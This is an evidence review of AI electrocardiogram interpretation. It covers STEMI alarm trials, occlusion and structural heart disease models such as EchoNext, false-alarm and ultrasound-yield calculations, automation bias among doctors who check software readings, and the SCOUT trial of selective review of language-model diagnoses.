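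Blood tests provide evidence that an ECG can't, though a troponin test done early in a heart attack can still be normal. *Artificial intelligence applied to electrocardiogram* (2025), a prospective study at several hospitals, found that combining an AI reading with the HEART score identified heart attacks better than the score alone. The score covers the patient's history, ECG, age, risk factors and troponin. Doctors usually confirm or rule out a thickened ventricle with an ultrasound scan, which is rarely urgent.

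### Do AI alarms speed up treatment?

ARISE, a trial at a hospital in Taipei, randomly assigned 43,994 patients by date to AI-assisted or usual care. According to MDedge's *AI-ECG gets STEMI patients to cath lab sooner*, the AI read each ECG and sent any high-risk alarm to both the front-line doctor and the cardiologist on duty. Only 145 patients had a STEMI, 77 in the AI group and 68 in the usual-care group.

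The main result was a shorter door-to-balloon time, the time from a patient's arrival until a cardiologist opens the artery with a balloon. *AI Applications in Electrocardiography for Ischemic and Structural Heart Disease* reports a median of 82.0 minutes with AI and 96.0 without. The slowest cases improved most. The slowest quarter of patients waited more than 89.5 minutes in the AI group, compared with more than 137 in usual care. The alarm may therefore have helped mainly by catching patients whom doctors would otherwise have recognised late.

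Faster reading alone would save much less time. *An Artificial Intelligence-Based Alarm Strategy Facilitates Management of Acute Myocardial Infarction* reports that an earlier alarm, which combined chest pain, the ECG and troponin, cut the median time from ECG to alerting the catheterisation team from six minutes to four. In ambulances in Taiwan, an AI model took an average of 37 seconds to reply, compared with 113 seconds for online doctors, according to *Artificial intelligence-assisted remote detection of ST-elevation myocardial infarction*.

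It is less clear whether the Taipei patients ended up healthier. ACC's *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Rapid Identification of ST-Elevation Myocardial Infarction With Electrocardiogram* (2023), which summarises the trial's first results, reports similar heart function and length of stay in the two groups. The later review cites fewer cardiac deaths with AI (odds ratio 0.73, *p* = 0.029) and suggests that more consistent treatment times contributed. That explanation is implausible because, for an odds ratio of 0.73 to reach that *p*-value, the trial must have recorded about 200 cardiac deaths, more than its total number of STEMIs. Most of the deaths must have been in patients without STEMI, so chance or some other effect of the AI is a more likely cause. The review adds that the researchers did not analyse all patients in their assigned groups, which may have favoured the AI.

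A hospital in Busan, South Korea, tried a similar approach without randomising. *Real-Time Integration of an AI-Based ECG Interpretation System in the Emergency Department* (2026) reports that its emergency department displayed the AI's reading on alternate days, for 1,524 patients in all. Mean door-to-balloon time was 40.0 minutes on AI days and 47.3 on the others, but the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment for shift, weekday and month. In patients with unusual symptoms, such as stomach pain or dizziness, time to treatment was 42.3 minutes on AI days and 57.1 on the others. This fits the Taipei finding that AI helps most when doctors are slow to suspect a heart attack.

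### Blocked arteries without ST elevation

Fast specialist review could save more time for patients whose blocked artery doesn't cause enough ST elevation to meet the diagnostic criteria. In Cologne, the median time from ECG to balloon treatment was 3 hours 33 minutes for these patients and 1 hour 51 minutes for those with ST elevation. Only 28% of the first group were treated within two hours. Hospital death rates were similar in the two groups (8.1% and 10%), so the patients who waited longer were not at much lower risk.

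Macherey-Meyer and colleagues ran Powerful Medical's network on old ECGs from 4,085 patients with chest pain. The network detected 73 of 104 blocked arteries, while a physician applying the STEMI criteria detected 30. Among the 2,999 patients whose blood tests had ruled out a heart attack, the network would have prompted 20 needless catheterisations, compared with 150 for the criteria. Meyers, who owns shares in the company, decided which patients had a blocked artery, but did so without knowing the network's predictions.

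The STEMI criteria are an easy standard to beat, because doctors can beat them too. Meyers and colleagues had two emergency doctors read ECGs for subtler signs. Among 808 patients, the first doctor recognised 86% of blocked arteries and the criteria detected 41%, with false alarm rates of 9% and 6%. But both doctors had helped develop the approach, and one had trained the other, so ordinary doctors would probably do worse.

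The same company's network had no advantage over experienced cardiologists in a study from Porto. *External validation of the PMcardio AI-ECG model for detecting occlusion myocardial infarction* (Alves, Viana and colleagues, 2026) covered 812 patients with confirmed heart attacks, 679 of whom had an occlusion. The network detected 58.9% of the occlusions, the cardiologists 59.8% and the STEMI criteria 54.2%. The network also raised slightly more false alarms than the cardiologists. A clinic whose staff know only the STEMI criteria therefore has more to gain from the network than a hospital with an expert reader on call.

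AI's apparently much larger advantage over doctors in a study from Bolzano, Italy, is in PPV, not in the share of occlusions found. The European Society of Cardiology (ESC, 2026) announced that human ECG reading "correctly identified occlusive MI in 42% of cases", while AI did so in 84%. The published abstract, *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiography algorithm for detection of occlusive myocardial infarction* (Nani, Donazzan and colleagues, 2026), covers 1,490 patients with suspected acute coronary syndrome but no ST elevation. Doctors followed the usual pathway of ECG and repeated troponin tests and sent 283 patients for imaging of the coronary arteries. About 118 of them (42%) had an occlusion.

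The AI flagged 108 patients on the first ECG, and 91 of them (84%) had an occlusion. It missed 27, so its sensitivity was 77%. The usual pathway eventually found all 118, but only because the study had no other way of identifying occlusions. A fair comparison with the AI would need the share that doctors recognised from the first ECG, which the abstract doesn't give. The results suggest that the AI could identify 91 patients before the blood tests came back, with 17 false alarms. They also show why a negative AI reading must not stop the blood tests, which caught the other 27.

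DIFOCCULT-3, a trial of 6,007 patients with suspected heart attacks, tests whether doctors should look for signs of blocked arteries directly instead of relying on ST elevation. On days assigned to the new approach, doctors used clinical judgement, AI readings and bedside ultrasound. Aslanger, Aggul and colleagues (2026) report in *The new occlusive/non-occlusive MI paradigm* that among patients without diagnostic ST elevation, this approach detected 63.7% of occlusions, compared with 7.1% for the guidelines' criteria for a high-risk NSTEMI. False alarms rose from 3.6% to 20.1% of patients without an occlusion. Some of the abstract's counts do not match its percentages, and the design can't separate the AI's contribution from that of the ultrasound and the extra attention. The trial's main outcomes are deaths and readmissions within a year, according to Syfrah's copy of the registry entry,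 and no results for these appear to be public.

A Swiss trial may isolate the effect of AI. It is randomising 500 patients with suspected heart attacks but no clear STEMI to care with or without Powerful Medical's network, and is due to finish collecting its main results in August 2027, according to Syfrah (2025). *Artificial intelligence-enhanced electrocardiography for acute myocardial infarction detection* (2026) reviewed 88 existing studies and found that most were retrospective and only a minority tested the model on outside data.

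### What false alarms cost

*Artificial intelligence–based ECG as a triage tool for acute myocardial infarction* (Gaelzer, Malik and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten observational studies with 94,510 participants. AI detected 94.4% of STEMIs and raised a false alarm in 2.5% of patients without one. It detected 65.0% of NSTEMIs, with a false alarm rate of 12.5%. The pooled PPV for all heart attacks was 73.3%, so about one alarm in four was false, but the true PPV could be anywhere from 50% to 88%.

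In an ordinary emergency department, a much higher share of alarms would be false. In the earlier example of 10,000 triage ECGs, 57 came from patients with a STEMI. At the pooled rates, AI would detect 54 of them and raise 249 false alarms, for a PPV of 18%. The alarm in Taipei had a much higher PPV, 89.5%, which implies only about nine false alarms among nearly 22,000 patients if it detected all 77 STEMIs. The hospital probably used a much stricter cut-off, which would reduce false alarms but miss more heart attacks.

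The burden of false alarms depends on what happens after each one. If an emergency doctor spent two minutes checking each tracing, the 249 false alarms would take about eight hours in total, spread over 10,000 patients. If every alarm called in the catheterisation team, the hospital would call the team in needlessly four to five times for every real STEMI. A needless catheterisation exposes the patient to bleeding and other complications, and occupies a team that another patient may need. The Busan researchers also list unnecessary blood-thinning treatment and alert fatigue as harms, though they could not measure either.

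Busan's AI detected 96.7% of STEMIs, compared with 68.3% for the doctors, but it also wrongly flagged more of the other ECGs (24.1% compared with 15.5%). The published percentages are consistent with a comparison of only 118 ECGs, 60 of them STEMIs, so these rates are imprecise and probably don't apply to ordinary triage.

Doctors quite often call in the team needlessly, and AI might prevent some of those calls. Three studies tested AI on ECGs from patients for whom doctors had already called the team. ACC's *AI-Based ECG Analysis Significantly Improves STEMI Detection, Reduces False Activations* (2025) describes a test on 1,032 emergency activations of the team at three US centres, 42% of them false. *An artificial intelligence model for electrocardiogram detection of occlusion myocardial infarction* (Cooper, Genova and colleagues, 2025) covers 304 activations at a Houston hospital, and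 *Performance of Artificial Intelligence–Powered ECG Analysis in Suspected ST-Segment Elevation Myocardial Infarction* covers 2,523 from a US registry. The table shows what would have happened if the AI could cancel the call. The counts in the first and third rows are calculated from published percentages.

| Activations | Needless calls cancelled | Real heart attacks dismissed | Needless calls cancelled per heart attack dismissed |
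|---|---|---|---|
| Three US centres | 349 of 431 | 48 of 601 | 7.3 |
| Houston | 86 of 118 | 20 of 186 | 4.3 |
| US registry, 2018–2022 | 106 of 133 | 129 of 2,076 | 0.8 |

The last row leaves out 314 patients who had a heart attack but no artery that clearly caused it. Even so, it shows that the effect of letting the AI veto calls depends heavily on how often doctors are right. Where 42% of calls are needless, a veto would prevent seven needless calls for each heart attack it dismissed. The heart attacks dismissed would outnumber the needless calls prevented where doctors are nearly always right. It would be safer for the AI's disagreement to prompt a quick call to a cardiologist while the team is already on its way.

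These gains are also hypothetical. *Artificial Intelligence for Cardiac Ischemia Detection* notes that the fall in false activations at the three US centres is modelled, because the researchers ran the AI afterwards. Cooper and colleagues add that such studies can't fairly compare the AI's sensitivity with routine care's, because they leave out patients whose heart attacks doctors missed.

In Houston, the AI's accuracy varied with the cause of the false alarm. It correctly dismissed 15 of 17 caused by a thickened left ventricle, but only 9 of 16 recorded after a cardiac arrest and 5 of 14 with no clear explanation. It was right about all seven patients with left bundle branch block, a conduction fault that distorts the ST segment, and all three with a pacemaker rhythm. By the rule of three, three correct results out of three put almost no limit on the true error rate, so pacemaker ECGs should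 still go to a person.

### Speed and unusable recordings in telehealth

From August 2023 to March 2024, six emergency facilities in Goiânia with no cardiologist on site sent 25,346 ECGs to a centre in São Paulo. AI software there marked ECGs with suspicious ST changes as a priority, and 17 cardiologists wrote all the reports. The median report took 75 seconds. Accorsi and colleagues credit the AI for this speed, but they had no comparison group, and the cardiologists in Minas Gerais are faster, at 47 seconds for emergency ECGs.

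STEMI reports took much longer, with a median of 375 seconds. A quarter took more than 655 seconds, over the service's own ten-minute limit. The researchers attribute this to cardiologists discussing other possible diagnoses before committing scarce catheterisation facilities. Moving an ECG to the front of the queue can't shorten that discussion, but a faster way to reach the doctor at the bedside or see the patient's old ECG might.

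The centre did not analyse 3,187 of the recordings (12.6%). The reported reasons were interference (953), flat lines (628), swapped leads (506) and atrial fibrillation (633), which leaves 467 unexplained. Atrial fibrillation is an odd reason to exclude an ECG, since cardiologists diagnose it every day. The three technical faults account for about 8% of all recordings.

If STEMIs were as common in the excluded recordings as in the rest, about 29 of those patients had one. The researchers did not track whether staff sent a new tracing, so nobody knows how long these patients waited for a reading. A service that escalates only positive findings would leave them at the back of the queue. The software could instead reject a bad recording while the patient is still connected and show the technician which electrode to check. A flat line usually means a loose wire, but someone has to check the patient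 to be sure.

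## What should happen when AI reports disease that no reader can see?

A cardiologist can check an AI alarm for a STEMI or a heart block by looking at the tracing. Neural networks can also detect structural heart disease, such as weak pumping or a narrowed valve, from patterns too subtle for human readers, sometimes in an ECG that an expert would call normal. Rereading the tracing can't confirm or refute such a finding, so checking it requires a different test, usually an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan that shows the heart's walls and valves in motion.

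### EchoNext against cardiologists

A faulty valve can affect an ECG even though an ECG records electrical activity, not movement. The fault puts the heart under extra pressure or makes it pump extra blood, and *Artificial intelligence in valvular heart disease* explains that this changes the size of the chambers and how current travels through them. Cardiologists know the coarser signs of these changes, such as conduction delays. A network can learn subtler signs, and so outperform cardiologists, if its developers label each training ECG with the patient's ultrasound result instead of a cardiologist's reading.

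Researchers at NewYork-Presbyterian Hospital and Columbia University trained a network called EchoNext on more than a million ECGs paired with heart ultrasounds. It uses the ECG waveform, the patient's age and sex, and five standard measurements such as the QRS duration. It looks for any of several conditions, including weak pumping, a thickened left ventricle, valve disease and high pressure in the arteries of the lungs.

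NewYork-Presbyterian reports that 13 cardiologists made 3,200 ECG reviews, half with EchoNext's output and half without. EchoNext scored 77%, while the cardiologists scored 64% on their own and 69% with its help. The hospital describes these scores as the share of heart problems found, but TechTarget's *OpenEvidence brings AI-powered heart disease detection to doctors* describes the 64% as accuracy, which would be the share of all ECGs judged correctly. The ranking is probably the same on either measure, because Pérez and Bordallo report in *AI can detect heart conditions from electrocardiograms with greater accuracy than cardiologists* that the model did better on accuracy, sensitivity and specificity (the share of people without disease whom it correctly leaves unflagged). They also report that the 3,200 reviews covered only 150 ECGs, each read repeatedly, so the 77% could be off by at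 least seven points in either direction.

The cardiologists who saw EchoNext's output did worse than EchoNext alone. They must have overruled it more often when it was right than when it was wrong, probably because they had little evidence in the tracing to help them decide which findings to believe. Requiring a cardiologist to agree with such a finding before anyone acts on it could therefore reduce accuracy. Pérez and Bordallo point out that the comparison was somewhat unfair because the cardiologists had no medical history and could not examine the patient.

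The hospital also ran EchoNext on nearly 85,000 patients who had never had an echocardiogram, without telling their doctors the results. It flagged 9% of them, more than 7,500 people. Within a year, doctors sent 55% of the flagged patients for a first echocardiogram. Nearly three-quarters of those scanned had structural disease, about twice the usual rate for a first scan. NewYork-Presbyterian estimates that scanning the rest would have revealed about 2,000 more cases. The true number is probably lower, because the estimate assumes disease was equally common in the unscanned patients, and doctors presumably scanned those with more symptoms.

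### The Imperial College tool

Researchers at Imperial College London presented a similar tool in August 2026. According to the British Heart Foundation's *AI finds hidden heart disease in under two seconds*, the researchers first trained it on 10.6 million ECGs with their written reports, then on 72,475 ECGs with scan results. In a test on 5,442 US patients, it detected 77% of those with weak pumping and 90% of those with aortic stenosis, a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart. In another group of 61,520 US patients, it detected 81% and 80%, respectively.

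The charity that funded the work gives no false alarm rates, and without them the detection rates are hard to judge, since a program that flagged everyone would detect every case. It does give the AUC, which measures how well the tool ranks patients with the condition above those without it. For aortic stenosis in the larger group, the AUC was 0.73. If scores for people with and without the condition follow bell curves of equal width, a tool with that AUC would have to flag about half of the people without the condition to detect 80% of cases. For weak pumping, the AUC was 0.90, which implies false alarms in roughly 18% of people without it.

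The tool may be no better than one that anyone can already download. EchoNext's developers have released a version called EchoNext-Mini with a public test set of 5,442 ECGs. Imperial's smaller group has the same number, so it is probably the same set. *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease* (Otabor, Hassan and colleagues, 2026) reports EchoNext-Mini's AUC on the public set as 0.85 for weak pumping, compared with Imperial's 0.86, and 0.86 for aortic stenosis, compared with Imperial's 0.85.

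### How many ultrasounds for each case?

The number of ultrasounds needed to find one case depends mostly on how common the disease is. In June 2026 the FDA cleared EchoNext on the basis of 102,219 patients from four health systems in the United States and Canada, all of whom had had both an ECG and an ultrasound. The network's sensitivity was 73.7% and its specificity 75.2%. (The maker's summary calls the study retrospective in one place and "prospectively enrolled" in another.)

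Doctors had sent all these patients for a scan, and 34.8% had structural disease. The rate would be lower in most groups of people having a routine ECG. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have structural disease. EchoNext would flag 73.7% of the 50, or 37, and 24.8% of the other 950, or 236. The service would need 273 ultrasounds to find 37 cases, or 7.4 per case. The table repeats the calculation for other rates of disease, assuming the sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

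| Per 1,000 patients | Disease in 2% | Disease in 5% | Disease in 10% | Disease in 34.8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease, flagged | 15 | 37 | 74 | 256 |
| Disease, not flagged | 5 | 13 | 26 | 92 |
| No disease, flagged | 243 | 236 | 223 | 162 |
| Ultrasounds per case found | 17.5 | 7.4 | 4.0 | 1.6 |
| Ultrasounds per case if everyone had one | 50 | 20 | 10 | 2.9 |

In every column of the table, a larger share of ultrasounds find disease when EchoNext is used to select patients, but the number of ultrasounds could still overwhelm a service. If 5% of patients in the Minas Gerais telehealth network had structural disease, running EchoNext on the network's 8,000 daily ECGs would generate about 2,200 ultrasound requests a day.

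A stricter cut-off would reduce the number of ultrasounds needed. In the silent evaluation, where EchoNext flagged only 9% of patients, doctors found a case for about every 1.4 ultrasounds. But a stricter cut-off would also miss more disease. The evaluation can't show how much, because unflagged patients were not sent for scans as part of it.

Looking for several diseases at once also helps, because one ultrasound can check for all of them. *Emerging Artificial Intelligence Tools for the Screening of Structural and Valvular Heart Disease* explains that patients are more likely to have at least one of several diseases than any particular one, which raises the PPV. In the FDA data, 61.6% of patients flagged for any structural disease had one, but only 11.8% of those flagged for aortic stenosis had it.

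### Using a low score to skip the scan

Otabor and colleagues explain that EchoNext's developers distinguish two uses for these models. As a safety net, the model prompts an ultrasound for someone who would not otherwise have had one. As a gatekeeper, it helps decide whether a patient should get an ultrasound that their doctor wants.

Arends, Ahmetagic and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction of normal echocardiograms from 12-lead electrocardiograms using deep learning*, used records from two Dutch hospitals to build a model that identifies patients who could skip an echocardiogram. They report that more than 40% of first outpatient echocardiograms in general show nothing significant. They set the cut-off to detect 95% of disease and tested the model on past records from 4,024 outpatients, about 20% of whom had structural disease. The model would have avoided 1,130 echocardiograms (28.1%) and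 missed 41 patients with significant disease, or 1.0% of all patients and about 5% of those with disease. None of the 41 had severe disease, but by the rule of three, the rate of severe disease among skipped echocardiograms could still be as high as about 0.3%.

At the cut-off the FDA reviewed, EchoNext would be a poor way to decide who gets an ultrasound. It would avoid 58% of ultrasounds in patients like those in the FDA data, but it would miss 26% of patients with disease. Its cleared instructions therefore rule out using a negative result to decide against follow-up.

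### Two meanings of "normal"

When a service clears an ECG as "normal", it can mean that the tracing has no abnormality a competent reader would recognise, or that the patient has a low risk of heart disease. A normal tracing is not enough to support a claim of low risk.

The Utrecht and Minas Gerais studies of clearing tested something close to whether a tracing looks normal. Neither study used scans to check its normal labels, so a patient with an undiscovered weak heart would have counted as healthy. A service could use these results to support a claim that the tracings it clears look normal, but not that its patients are free of structural disease.

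If "normal" means only that the tracing looks normal, hidden structural disease is no reason to have a cardiologist review the recording, because the cardiologist would miss it too. But the service's report should make that limit clear, for example with "no abnormality visible on this recording; structural disease not assessed". Otherwise, a family doctor who reads only "normal" might cancel an ultrasound that a breathless patient needs.

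If "normal" means a low risk of disease, the service also has to run a structural model, and far fewer ECGs will be cleared. The Dutch gatekeeper classed 28% of outpatients as low risk, while DELTAnet labelled 52% of its patients normal. The comparison is rough because the patient groups differed. Of the outpatients classed as low risk, 3.6% still had significant disease.

It is also unclear how well structural models work on ECGs that cardiologists call normal, which are the ones a service would most want to clear. All the accuracy figures above come from test groups that also included people with visible conduction faults or signs of a thickened ventricle, who are easier to identify as ill. Sensitivity is therefore probably lower when the tracing looks normal.

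### What to do with a flag

The finding should go to the doctor responsible for the patient, who can order an ultrasound, rather than back to the ECG reader. That doctor can't tell from the tracing whether the model is right, but can check whether the flag is useful. The patient may already have a diagnosis or a recent scan, or may have a pacemaker, for which EchoNext is not intended. Structural disease usually develops over months or years, so a flag is seldom as urgent as an emergency visible on the ECG, unless the patient is breathless or has fainted.

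The doctor should see the flag and how often it is correct in similar patients (its PPV), not the model's raw score. When Otabor and colleagues tested EchoNext-Mini on 45,878 patients at a Boston hospital, its average score for aortic stenosis was 40%, although only 5% of the patients had it. Its scores for all 11 individual conditions were too high, while its overall score for structural disease was nearly accurate. The researchers could largely correct the individual scores using the rates of disease in the training data, without any ultrasound results from the Boston hospital.

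### Should every ECG go through such a model?

The best argument for acting on these reports is that some patients have serious, treatable disease that nobody suspects. NewYork-Presbyterian's *AI Model EchoNext Receives FDA Clearance to Aid Early Detection* describes a 45-year-old man who went to an emergency department with worsening breathlessness after exposure to wildfire smoke. Doctors treated him for asthma and sent him home. EchoNext had flagged his ECG as part of a trial, and a follow-up ultrasound revealed advanced heart muscle disease. He received a heart transplant six months after the diagnosis. One case can't show how often this happens, and both the hospital and EchoNext's lead developer have a financial stake in the company that sells it.

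But every false alarm worries a patient and leads to an unnecessary ultrasound, when ultrasound capacity is already short. One of the Imperial researchers told the British Heart Foundation that patients often wait several months for a scan. If capacity is fixed, moving a flagged patient up the queue pushes someone else back. That can still be worthwhile. In Boston, scanning the tenth of patients with the highest EchoNext-Mini scores would have found 19.1% of all structural disease, compared with 10% for a random tenth. The real gain would be smaller, because doctors don't choose patients at random.

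Medicare pays about $136 for each AI assessment (Hodson, 2026, *HeartSciences Launches New Version of MyoVista Insights with AI-ECG*). At EchoNext's accuracy, with disease in 5% of patients, that comes to about $3,700 for each case found, before any ultrasounds. EchoNext, however, is free to US doctors through OpenEvidence, which nearly two-thirds of them use, according to TechTarget. Doctors can therefore start using it before their hospitals have planned for the extra scans.

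Two randomised trials suggest that doctors can use such alerts without ordering more ultrasounds overall. In the first, with 22,641 patients in primary care, doctors who received AI results diagnosed weak pumping in 2.1% of patients, compared with 1.6% in the control group, according to *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care*. The second covered 13,631 hospital inpatients in Taiwan. *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* reports new diagnoses in 1.5% of the AI group and 1.1% of the control group, while about 17% of each group had an ultrasound. The AI led to one extra diagnosis for every 200 to 250 patients. Neither trial was designed to show whether those patients lived longer or felt better, according to *Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for assessment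 of left ventricular systolic dysfunction*.

Until trials show a benefit to patients, it makes more sense to run these models on selected groups than on every ECG. The FDA took a similar approach in August 2026 when it cleared a Tempus program that looks for high pressure in the lung arteries. The program is for people aged 40 or over who have symptoms such as breathlessness or swelling and no known history of the condition (Hodson, 2026, *FDA Clears AI Product that Detects Pulmonary Hypertension from Standard ECGs*). Disease is more common in such a group, so each ultrasound is more likely to find it, and the patient already has a reason to want an answer.

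## Does a human check catch the machine's errors?

A doctor's check makes an ECG service safer only if the doctor notices when the software is wrong. In experiments, doctors accepted many labels that were deliberately wrong, and hospital records show that some patients received unnecessary drugs after nobody corrected the software's error.

### How labels sway readers

Novotny, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *The Role of Computerized Diagnostic Proposals*, gave 100 ECGs to 30 junior doctors in Brno, Czech Republic, half of them training in cardiology. Each doctor read every ECG three times, at least four weeks apart. One reading had no label, one had a single label that was wrong half the time, and the last had four labels that always included the right one.

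The cardiology trainees accepted 89.6% of the correct single labels and 30.7% of the wrong ones. The other doctors accepted 87.5% and 42.3%, though the difference between the groups on wrong labels could be due to chance (p = 0.13). *Automation bias in medicine* (Bond and colleagues, 2018) appears to analyse the same readings. Its abstract reports that a wrong label reduced accuracy by 43% among the cardiology trainees and 59% among the others, but doesn't make clear whether these are percentage points. According to Novotny and colleagues, an earlier study by Tsai, Fridsma and Gatti, in which 30 residents read 23 ECGs, also found that wrong advice swayed readers.

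The doctors' confidence correlated only weakly with the quality of their readings (0.21 without a label, and 0.12 to 0.15 with a wrong one). A service therefore can't count on doctors to ask for help whenever the software has misled them.

Labels can still help on average, because most of them are right. GE HealthCare's *The future of algorithms for ECG interpretation* describes a study of about 900 clinicians and 60 ECGs in which clinicians were faster, more accurate and more confident when they had a computer reading. GE sells such software, but the result is plausible and compatible with the one from Brno.

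Experience seems to protect readers only partly from following a machine's errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested ratings they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct. When a later one was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

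None of these ECG experiments tested a modern neural network, and the closest recent evidence concerns language models. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports both effects, and Leon, Feng and He found that the most common failure was accepting flawed output on first review.

### When checking adds errors

Doctors also reject some correct labels. The table applies the Brno cardiology trainees' rates to 1,000 ECGs, assuming the trainees find the correct answer whenever they reject a wrong label.

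| Wrong labels from the software | Wrong labels the doctor accepts | Correct labels the doctor rejects | Errors after the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 123 | 62 | 185 |
| 100 | 31 | 94 | 125 |
| 20 | 6 | 102 | 108 |

The human check more than halves the errors if the software is wrong on 40% of ECGs, about the rate in the Polish study, but the same check multiplies them by five if the software is wrong on 2%. When the software is wrong on about 13%, the check leaves the number of errors unchanged.

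These numbers understate how well specialists would do. The Brno doctors were juniors with no information about the patients, and half of the labels they saw were wrong. Doctors using nearly flawless software would probably reject fewer of its correct labels, though they might also accept more of its rare mistakes. The table also gives every error the same weight. A check that adds 50 wrong opinions about minor ST changes but catches one heart attack the software missed may well be worth having.

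### What happens to patients

A wrong computer reading can change treatment even when it doesn't change the doctor's interpretation of the ECG. Southern and Arnsten (2009), in *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making*, gave 105 residents the same case and ECG. Some copies carried a false computer reading of acute ischaemia, and others had no computer reading. The two groups interpreted the ECG similarly, but 30% of those who saw the false reading recommended a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart, compared with 10% of the others. The study used only one ECG, but it suggests that comparing only doctors' written interpretations will underestimate the harm from computer errors.

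Doctors also miss software errors about atrial fibrillation in real patients. Bogun, Anh and colleagues (2004), in *Misdiagnosis of atrial fibrillation and its clinical consequences*, re-examined 2,298 ECGs from 1,085 patients that software had labelled as atrial fibrillation. The label was wrong on 442 ECGs from 382 patients, according to the abstract quoted on Dr. Smith's ECG Blog. For 92 of those patients (24%), the doctor who ordered the ECG had not corrected the label. According to *Black Box Warning*, a review of language models in medicine, 10% received unnecessary anticoagulants or drugs to control the rhythm.

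Doctors in Swedish primary care missed a larger share of such errors. In *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter*, software wrongly reported atrial fibrillation or flutter in 89 of 988 patients. Doctors left 36 of the 89 errors (40%) uncorrected, and 12 patients received anticoagulants they did not need.

The check still prevented a lot of needless treatment. A third of the Swedish patients with an uncorrected label, 12 in all, received anticoagulants they didn't need. If nobody had checked the labels, about 30 patients would have received them at the same rate.

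Both studies started from recordings the machine had labelled atrial fibrillation, so they measured how well doctors catch false alarms. How often doctors catch a false "normal" matters more for deciding which recordings can go unreviewed. The best available figure is still McLaren's, where doctors caught six of 16 heart attacks that the machine had labelled normal.

### If doctors saw only the hard cases

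If AI cleared normal ECGs, human readers would see a higher proportion of abnormal ones. For example, if half of a service's ECGs are normal and AI clears 60% of those, the share of abnormal ECGs in the readers' queue would rise from 50% to about 71%.

A queue with more disease in it could make readers more alert. In laboratory search tasks, people miss a larger share of targets when the targets are rare, so such a queue might lead to fewer misses. It might also lead readers to see disease in the normal ECGs that remain. Both effects are conjecture for ECGs.

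Fatigue is another plausible concern, since readers would no longer get easy tracings between difficult ones. The available evidence is only indirect. At Cedars-Sinai, Chiu and colleagues found that doctors were more likely to change a draft outside normal working hours. If tired doctors simply accepted the software's reading, they would probably change fewer drafts at those times. But patients who have an ECG at night may be sicker, so their drafts may need more changes. *Accuracy Screening for ST Elevation Myocardial Infarction in a Task-switching Simulation* found no link between interruptions and overall accuracy, although interrupted doctors who reported low confidence made more mistakes.

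*Computer errors in electrocardiography*, published in the 1990s, calls it "likely" that computer interpretation had already weakened doctors' ability to read ECGs, but that was an opinion. At four Polish centres, doctors performing colonoscopies without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations before the centres introduced AI and 22.4% afterwards. Other changes at the centres could explain some of the fall, and finding a growth on video is a different skill from reading an ECG.

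Trainees might lose more than specialists, because they would never learn how much healthy ECGs vary. A doctor who has rarely seen harmless ST elevation could mistake it for a heart attack. This too is conjecture. A hospital could reduce the risk cheaply by teaching from its archive of normal ECGs. Keeping specialists in practice would cost more, because they would have to keep reading some recordings that the AI could have cleared.

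### The SCOUT trial

A trial presented in August 2026 seems to support reviewing only the hard cases. Its main result is in the ESC talk's title, *Clinicians need to review only half of LLM outputs* (2026), which continues "to preserve diagnostic accuracy". The full results don't appear to be public, so the details below come from the trial's registration.

The trial tested a language model, DeepSeek-V3.1, that read medical records and decided which type of coronary heart disease each patient had. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Scalable Clinical Oversight of Large Language Models Via Uncertainty Triangulation (SCOUT)* lists seven cardiologists and trainees at Fuwai Hospital in Beijing and 110 cases. SCOUT uses three signals to decide which answers a doctor should review:

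- whether a different language model gives the same answer
- whether the original model gives the same answer when asked repeatedly
- whether another model finds a logical flaw in the original model's reasoning

SCOUT accepts low-uncertainty answers without review and sends the rest to a doctor, who also sees the model's reasoning and the results of the uncertainty checks. According to Syfrah's copy of the registration, doctors in the comparison arm reviewed every case and saw the model's answer and reasoning. The main outcome was review time, which should fall almost automatically if doctors skip half the cases. Diagnostic accuracy was a secondary outcome.

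The trial is too small to show that skipping cases was safe. The registration assigns 56 cases to SCOUT, so doctors would have skipped about 28. Even if the model was right on all 28, its true error rate on such cases could be as high as about 11%. Having seven doctors doesn't make this estimate more precise, because SCOUT accepted the same answers for all of them. The comparison arm apparently used a different set of 54 cases, which may have been easier or harder.

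Having doctors review every recording may also have been a weak standard for comparison, because they saw the AI's answer and could have accepted its mistakes. If they did, skipping the review would have been just as accurate, but that would not show that the AI's answers were right.

SCOUT provides little evidence about how many ECGs could go unread. Its model classified disease from written records, whereas a service that clears ECGs has to find rare emergencies among many healthy people. For ECG networks, ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout are close equivalents of two of SCOUT's signals, but its check on reasoning has no close equivalent because most ECG networks produce only scores. The figure of one half depends on the model, the cases and the cut-off, so it can't be applied to ECGs.

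### Other ways to combine doctor and AI

One way to limit over-reliance is to have doctors record their own reading before they see the AI's. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025) tested this order in radiography rather than ECG reading. Participants gave an answer, saw the AI's feedback and could then change their answer. Correct feedback raised accuracy by 13.4 percentage points, and wrong feedback lowered it by 4.8 points (9.6 among students). These losses are much smaller than the 37 to 60 points in the mammography experiment, but the tasks and readers differed too much to attribute the difference to the order alone.

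Doctors who judge a case before seeing the AI's answer still struggle to tell when the AI is right. In *Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy* (2026), 32 throat specialists judged each case before seeing an AI assessment of the patient's voice. When they disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer 39% of the time if it was right and 30% of the time if it was wrong. Their accuracy improved but stayed below the AI's, as it did for the cardiologists who used EchoNext.

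An independent reading also gives up the time that readers save by starting from a draft, which may be substantial. Buzby (2026), in *AI-interpreted echocardiograms comparable to human reports, may halve reading time*, reports on a trial of heart ultrasounds in which cardiologists could not tell AI drafts from human ones. A service could limit the lost time by requiring an independent reading only for certain ECGs, such as those from patients with chest pain.

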